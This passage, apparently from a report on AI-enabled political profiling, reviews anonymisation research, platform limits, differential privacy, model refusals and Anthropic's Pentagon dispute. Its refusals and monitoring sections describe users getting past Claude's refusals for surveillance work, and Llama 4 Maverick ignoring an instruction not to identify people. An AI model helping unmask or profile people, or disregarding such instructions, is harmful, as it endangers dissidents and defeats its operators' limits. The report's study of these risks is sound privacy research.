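American agencies can also combine these roles, because a police force or intelligence agency may be able to buy the broker's guess. A federal agency that bought it would still have to comply with the Privacy Act, but a city police department would not. In its brief on voter lists, EPIC cites a 1981 Justice Department opinion that the Act covers records a federal agency receives from a state. The same should be true of records the agency buys.

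## 2024 to 2026: technical protections and how well they work

Where the law permits political profiling, or nobody enforces a ban on it, people have to rely on technical protections. Individuals can change what they post, platforms can make posts harder to collect, and AI companies can refuse to help with profiling. In tests, the best ways of rewriting a text roughly halved a language model's success at guessing facts about the author or identifying them. None of these protections affects existing copies of posts.

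### Deletion and separate accounts

Deleting a post helps most if nobody has copied it yet. Deleting it later may still be worthwhile, because an employer who looks someone up probably won't search an archive, but it doesn't protect against a government that has already collected the post.

A separate account for politics keeps a person's opinions away from their name and job, as long as nobody links that account to them. Overlap between accounts can reveal the link. In a test by Lermen and colleagues, people were easier to match when they mentioned the same films on both accounts. The researchers advise anyone who keeps a username for a long time to assume that others can link it to a name, and warn that the risk rises with every detail posted.

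Changing usernames regularly would make it harder for a searcher to connect an activist's accounts, but the activist would lose readers with each change. It also wouldn't hide the connection from the platform, which may have the same phone number on file for all the accounts.

### Rewriting a text before posting it

Most commercial tools for anonymising text mask names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items, but miss clues that require background knowledge. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a comment whose writer walked over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The comment names no place, but the left shark was a dancer in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer was probably living there.

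Staab and colleagues had shown in 2023 how well language models make such inferences. Their anonymiser uses the same ability as a defence:

1. A language model reads the text, guesses traits such as the author's age and location, and explains which clues it used.
2. A second model rewrites the passages containing those clues, either removing them or making them vaguer.
3. The first model guesses again from the new version alone. This continues until it can't guess any of the traits or has done a set number of rounds.

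The researchers tested this on 426 Reddit profiles and eight traits, using GPT-4 to rewrite the comments and to make the final guesses. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the traits correctly from the original comments, and 66.3% after a commercial Microsoft tool had masked parts of the comments. After three rounds of rewriting it got 45.3% right, and after five rounds 41.6%. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments without seeing any guesses about the traits, five rounds gave less protection than two rounds with the guesses.

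Some of the remaining correct guesses were vague. After three rounds, GPT-4 still got 46% of countries right but only 1% of cities. It could also guess correctly by relying on a stereotype, such as that someone who wrote about lipstick was a woman. Rewriting can't prevent that without changing what the text is about.

Each round also removes some of the meaning. Fifty people compared anonymised texts with the originals and rated how well the meaning was preserved. Their ratings averaged 0.79 out of 1 after one round, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. Microsoft's tool averaged only 0.47, presumably because it leaves gaps in the sentences.

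Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment, so five rounds on 1,000 comments would cost less than $175. Llama 3.1 did almost as well as GPT-4, and people can run it on their own computers if these are powerful enough. A dissident could therefore use it without sending the unedited text to an AI company.

The eight traits didn't include politics. A rewrite can hide a critic's city and job, but there would be little point in posting it if it also hid the criticism. For openly political posts, the method can therefore protect only the author's identity. Posts about subjects like cars and health can also reveal people's politics. The method might hide those clues, but Staab and colleagues didn't test this.

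### Clues that remain

An anonymiser of this kind needs a list of traits to look for. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *RAT-Bench*, generated texts about fictional people whose traits came from US census data. They counted a person as identifiable if a model could recover something like a phone number, or enough other traits that fewer than five Americans were likely to share them all. Among people whose details appeared in plain form, 2% were still identifiable when the guess-and-rewrite method had a complete list of the traits to hide, compared with 44% when it had a random third of the list.

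Krčo and colleagues also tested 12 other tools, which on average left 44% of people identifiable when the details appeared in plain form and 69% when they appeared in slang or unusual formats. When a text only implied the details, the tools barely helped, reducing the share of identifiable people from 32% to 28%. Many of the people who most need such tools don't write in English. Presidio, a free Microsoft tool, left 48% of people identifiable in English but 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while a tool based on GPT-4.1 did about equally well in all three languages.

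*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) measured how much someone who already knew three facts about a person could learn from an anonymised document describing them. Microsoft's commercial tool removed very little information from a set of medical case descriptions, leaving 74% by this measure, compared with 85% for the unedited documents.

However, the 74% includes symptoms and test results that the tool wasn't designed to remove, and it isn't the share of patients someone could identify. A better guide to that share is how often the three facts led to the right document, which was 92% of the time with the original documents, 79% after Microsoft's tool and 54% after the guess-and-rewrite method.

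The attacking model could not search the web in any of these tests. Wen and Li tested 12 combinations of models and settings, 11 of them with web search, on different versions of 143 of their fictional interviews. They chose interviews in which at least one combination had already identified the right person, so the first row of the table does not show a typical success rate.

| Change to the interviews | Characters changed | Average share of people named correctly |
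|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names, places and similar items masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Risky passages paraphrased, as chosen by a specially trained model | 0.91% | 48.4% |
| Names and similar items masked, then the text paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Risky passages removed, as chosen by the same trained model | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| True details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Wen and Li trained their small model on records of which passages had helped the attacking models find people. It worked much better than masking names, probably because an ordinary phrase about someone's role and project can identify them without a name.

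Adding false details gave the best protection on average, but at least one attacker still named the right person in 99 of the 143 interviews. Some models detected contradictions among the details and treated the false ones as transcription errors. False details can also lead a searcher to a real person unconnected to the text, which in a political investigation would protect the author but harm that person.

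Two other projects try to improve on guessing and rewriting. *GRASP* (2026) trains one model to rewrite the text, infer the author's traits and check that the meaning is preserved, so it can correct its own work. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) uses an AI agent's reasoning about who wrote a text to guide the rewriting. This may work poorly if models make up such reasoning after reaching an answer, as Kelsey Piper suspected.

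All these methods work on a text before its author posts it. The Reddit comments that Staab and colleagues rewrote were already in several large public collections, so anyone with a copy of one could still have read the originals even if the users had later edited or deleted them. Editing an old post can even draw attention to it, since someone who has both versions can see what the author wanted to hide.

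### How people react to their own profile

People are unlikely to use any of these protections unless they realise how much their posts reveal. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson had 262 people spend at least five minutes on a simulated social network where all the other users were bots. The participants thought they were giving feedback on a new platform. The researchers then offered to show them what GPT-4o inferred about their age, gender, region and personality, and 218 received a report.

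GPT-4o got participants' gender right 78% of the time and their age 43% of the time. Some participants were "freaked out", and several were happy that it underestimated their age. Yu and colleagues found that people who did more on the site tended to rate their profiles as more accurate, but the correlation was tiny (0.093).

Just after the demonstration, 56.7% of participants said they expected to think more carefully about what they did online. This is a modest result, given that the demonstration was surprising and people may give the answer they think researchers want. The study didn't check whether anyone later posted differently, and GPT-4o didn't infer anyone's politics. Most participants already considered themselves protective of their data, yet some had typed their region into their profiles, so it could be found without AI.

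### Limits on copying and keeping data

Platforms can limit how much data each user downloads, detect programs that copy pages automatically, and restrict bulk exports. Lermen and colleagues suggest all three but didn't test them.

Suppose a site lets each account download 100,000 comments an hour. One account would need more than a year to copy a billion comments, while 100 accounts could do it in just over four days if the site didn't notice they were working together. But downloading one person's 500 comments would take seconds under any limit that let ordinary users browse. Such limits therefore give much more protection to people a government hasn't noticed than to people it already suspects.

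They also do nothing against a government that can order the platform to hand over its data or can buy a copy from someone else. They hinder archivists and researchers, including those who discovered many of these risks by studying bulk downloads from Reddit and Twitter.

Keeping pages out of search results would make some people harder to identify. But two of the strongest models that Wen and Li tested had already learned about many of the people in training, and they would still have made about half of their correct identifications under protections that affected only search.

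Keeping data for less time is more dependable, because nobody can search records that no longer exist. It works best for records that only one company holds, such as location logs. If a phone company deletes these after 90 days, a government that takes power next year can't use them to find out who attended a rally today. But a law or court order can override the company's deletion policy, as a court order did for ChatGPT conversations in 2025.

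### Why protections for tables don't suit text

Organisations that publish data about people can use two well-known protections for it, but both were designed for tables and databases. The first, k-anonymity, requires each record to match at least k − 1 others in every column that could help identify someone. If k is 5, a publisher might replace ages with age ranges and towns with regions until at least five people share each combination.

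K-anonymity is harder to apply to free text than to a table, because text has no columns, almost any detail in it might identify someone, and people can express the same detail in many ways. Even in a table, k-anonymity can fail to hide a person's politics. If all five people in a matching group belong to the same opposition party, anyone who knows that a neighbour is one of the five also knows the neighbour's party.

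The second protection, differential privacy, limits how much one person's data can affect what is published. In its basic form, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the publisher chooses ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so any result would be almost as likely without that person's data. If ε is 3, the factor is about 20.

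Differential privacy works well for counts. A city could add a small random number to its count of phones near a square, and nobody could tell from the published figure whether a particular phone was there. The method is less suited to posts, because each post is one person's contribution, which is what differential privacy is supposed to hide.

A publisher can instead train a model on private documents under differential privacy and release new documents that the model writes. Xin and colleagues tried this with the medical descriptions. Without differential privacy, someone could recover 48% of the original information from the invented descriptions. With it, the figure fell to 8% to 10%, but the descriptions were nearly useless. A model that read them answered 41% to 42% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 44% when it had no patient descriptions. One description was also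 inconsistent, giving a patient good general health but a fast pulse, pain throughout the back and limbs, and a growth on the abdomen.

Even the loosest setting, ε = 1,024, cut the recoverable information to 10%. Because the formal guarantee at that setting is almost meaningless, much of the protection probably came from the text being incoherent.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that nobody can write general rules for removing private information from free text, because whether something is private depends on the context. It concludes that "any claim for data privacy based on sanitization is always outdated". This is a particular problem with retroactive inference, since a publisher can test a dataset only against the tools available at the time. Lermen and colleagues suggest that before releasing a dataset, researchers at least check whether AI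 agents can identify people in it. If the agents succeed, that would be a good reason not to publish, but their failure wouldn't prove that next year's models will fail too.

### Refusals

AI companies train their models to refuse some harmful requests, but none of these studies measured how often models refuse to infer someone's politics. In the study of Reddit and Debate.org, GPT-4o sorted tens of thousands of texts by party, so it can't have refused very often. A useful test would repeat the same request in several languages and with different stated purposes, from academic research to police work.

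There is more evidence about refusals to identify people or guess other traits. Krčo and colleagues found that GPT-5 often refused to guess traits, so they used the older GPT-4.1 for their tests. When Wen and Li instructed models not to identify anyone, the average share of people named correctly fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. It fell to zero in two of the 12 combinations. Llama 4 Maverick seems not to have followed the instruction, since its score rose from 42.7% to 47.6%.

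Withholding a name doesn't always protect the person. In 37% of the cases where a model declined to give a name, it had already found the right one in its search results. In 58%, it still described the person in detail, for example by job and employer, which might be enough for someone else to identify them. The instruction to withhold names also came from the researchers, and an official who controlled the system could leave it out.

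In the surveillance cases in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), Claude refused inconsistently, and users sometimes overcame its refusals. It refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda from the two Iranian units, but did not refuse many of their requests for help with surveillance software. In the Syrian operation, it declined to help with covert interrogation or to create fake personas on a large scale, but it did help plan the recruitment of informants. In one of the Chinese cases, it complied over many sessions, and no safeguard stopped it.

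The report gives a refusal rate for only one of its surveillance cases, in which an Iranian was building malware and fake login pages to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's direct and obviously malicious requests. Malware is easier to recognise than profiling, so the rate may not apply to profiling requests.

Profiling is hard to recognise because each step looks like ordinary work, and the aim may become clear only when someone combines the results. Journalists summarise a politician's old posts, employers look up applicants and librarians search for texts on similar subjects. A model that refused to summarise or search would be useless to them. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* reports that models typically rejected only explicit requests to identify an author. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably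 block the kind of matching they demonstrated.

### Monitoring and bans

The base rate problem affects AI companies too. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests to summarise someone's posts are part of an attempt to unmask a critic, and that a detector catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the innocent requests. It would flag 10,089 requests in total, and fewer than one in 100 of those would be part of such an attempt.

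Reviewing all of an account's activity makes it clearer what the account is being used for. But the company then has to keep and examine conversations, including those of dissidents, which creates another digital history that a government might demand.

Anthropic banned the accounts in its surveillance cases, and in some cases it also gave identifying details to other companies and the authorities. Sharing information can help when banned users move to another service. A tip from OpenAI about repeat offenders on OpenAI's service led Anthropic to a propaganda network in Kenya that was also using Claude.

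A banned user loses access to the company's model but keeps everything the model has already produced. Lakana 360, for example, kept working in Mali after Anthropic banned the consultant who built it.

Users can also avoid bans by running a model on their own computers. Two of the five best performers in Wen and Li's main test, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and no company can revoke the downloaded copies.

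### Anthropic and the Pentagon

When a government buys an AI model, the contract can forbid some uses. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court's account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security work but kept bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth declared its model Claude a supply chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

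The contract's wording matters for political profiling because American law seldom restricts what an agency infers from public posts. Whatever the Pentagon intended, a contract that allowed every lawful use could let it infer the politics of millions of Americans. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would probably prevent that, but it wouldn't protect foreigners.

The Pentagon's central argument is that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations, according to *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026). There is also a democratic argument for its position, since voters can replace a government but have no say in a company's terms.

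Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The company also argues that letting the decision stand would give him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives.

Courts have reached different conclusions about two parallel measures against Anthropic. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company, calling its designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under the ruling, the Pentagon can choose another supplier but can't tell its contractors to stop unrelated business with Anthropic, and the government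 can't order other federal agencies to cut ties.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. It found "ample support" for the conclusion that using Claude in the department's systems was a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. By then the Pentagon was already close to moving its classified AI work to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

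On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and 17 former officials from both parties supported the request. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November, when the court had not yet decided, that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon can buy from a company that accepts its terms, so a contractual ban on surveillance protects people only if every capable supplier insists on one.
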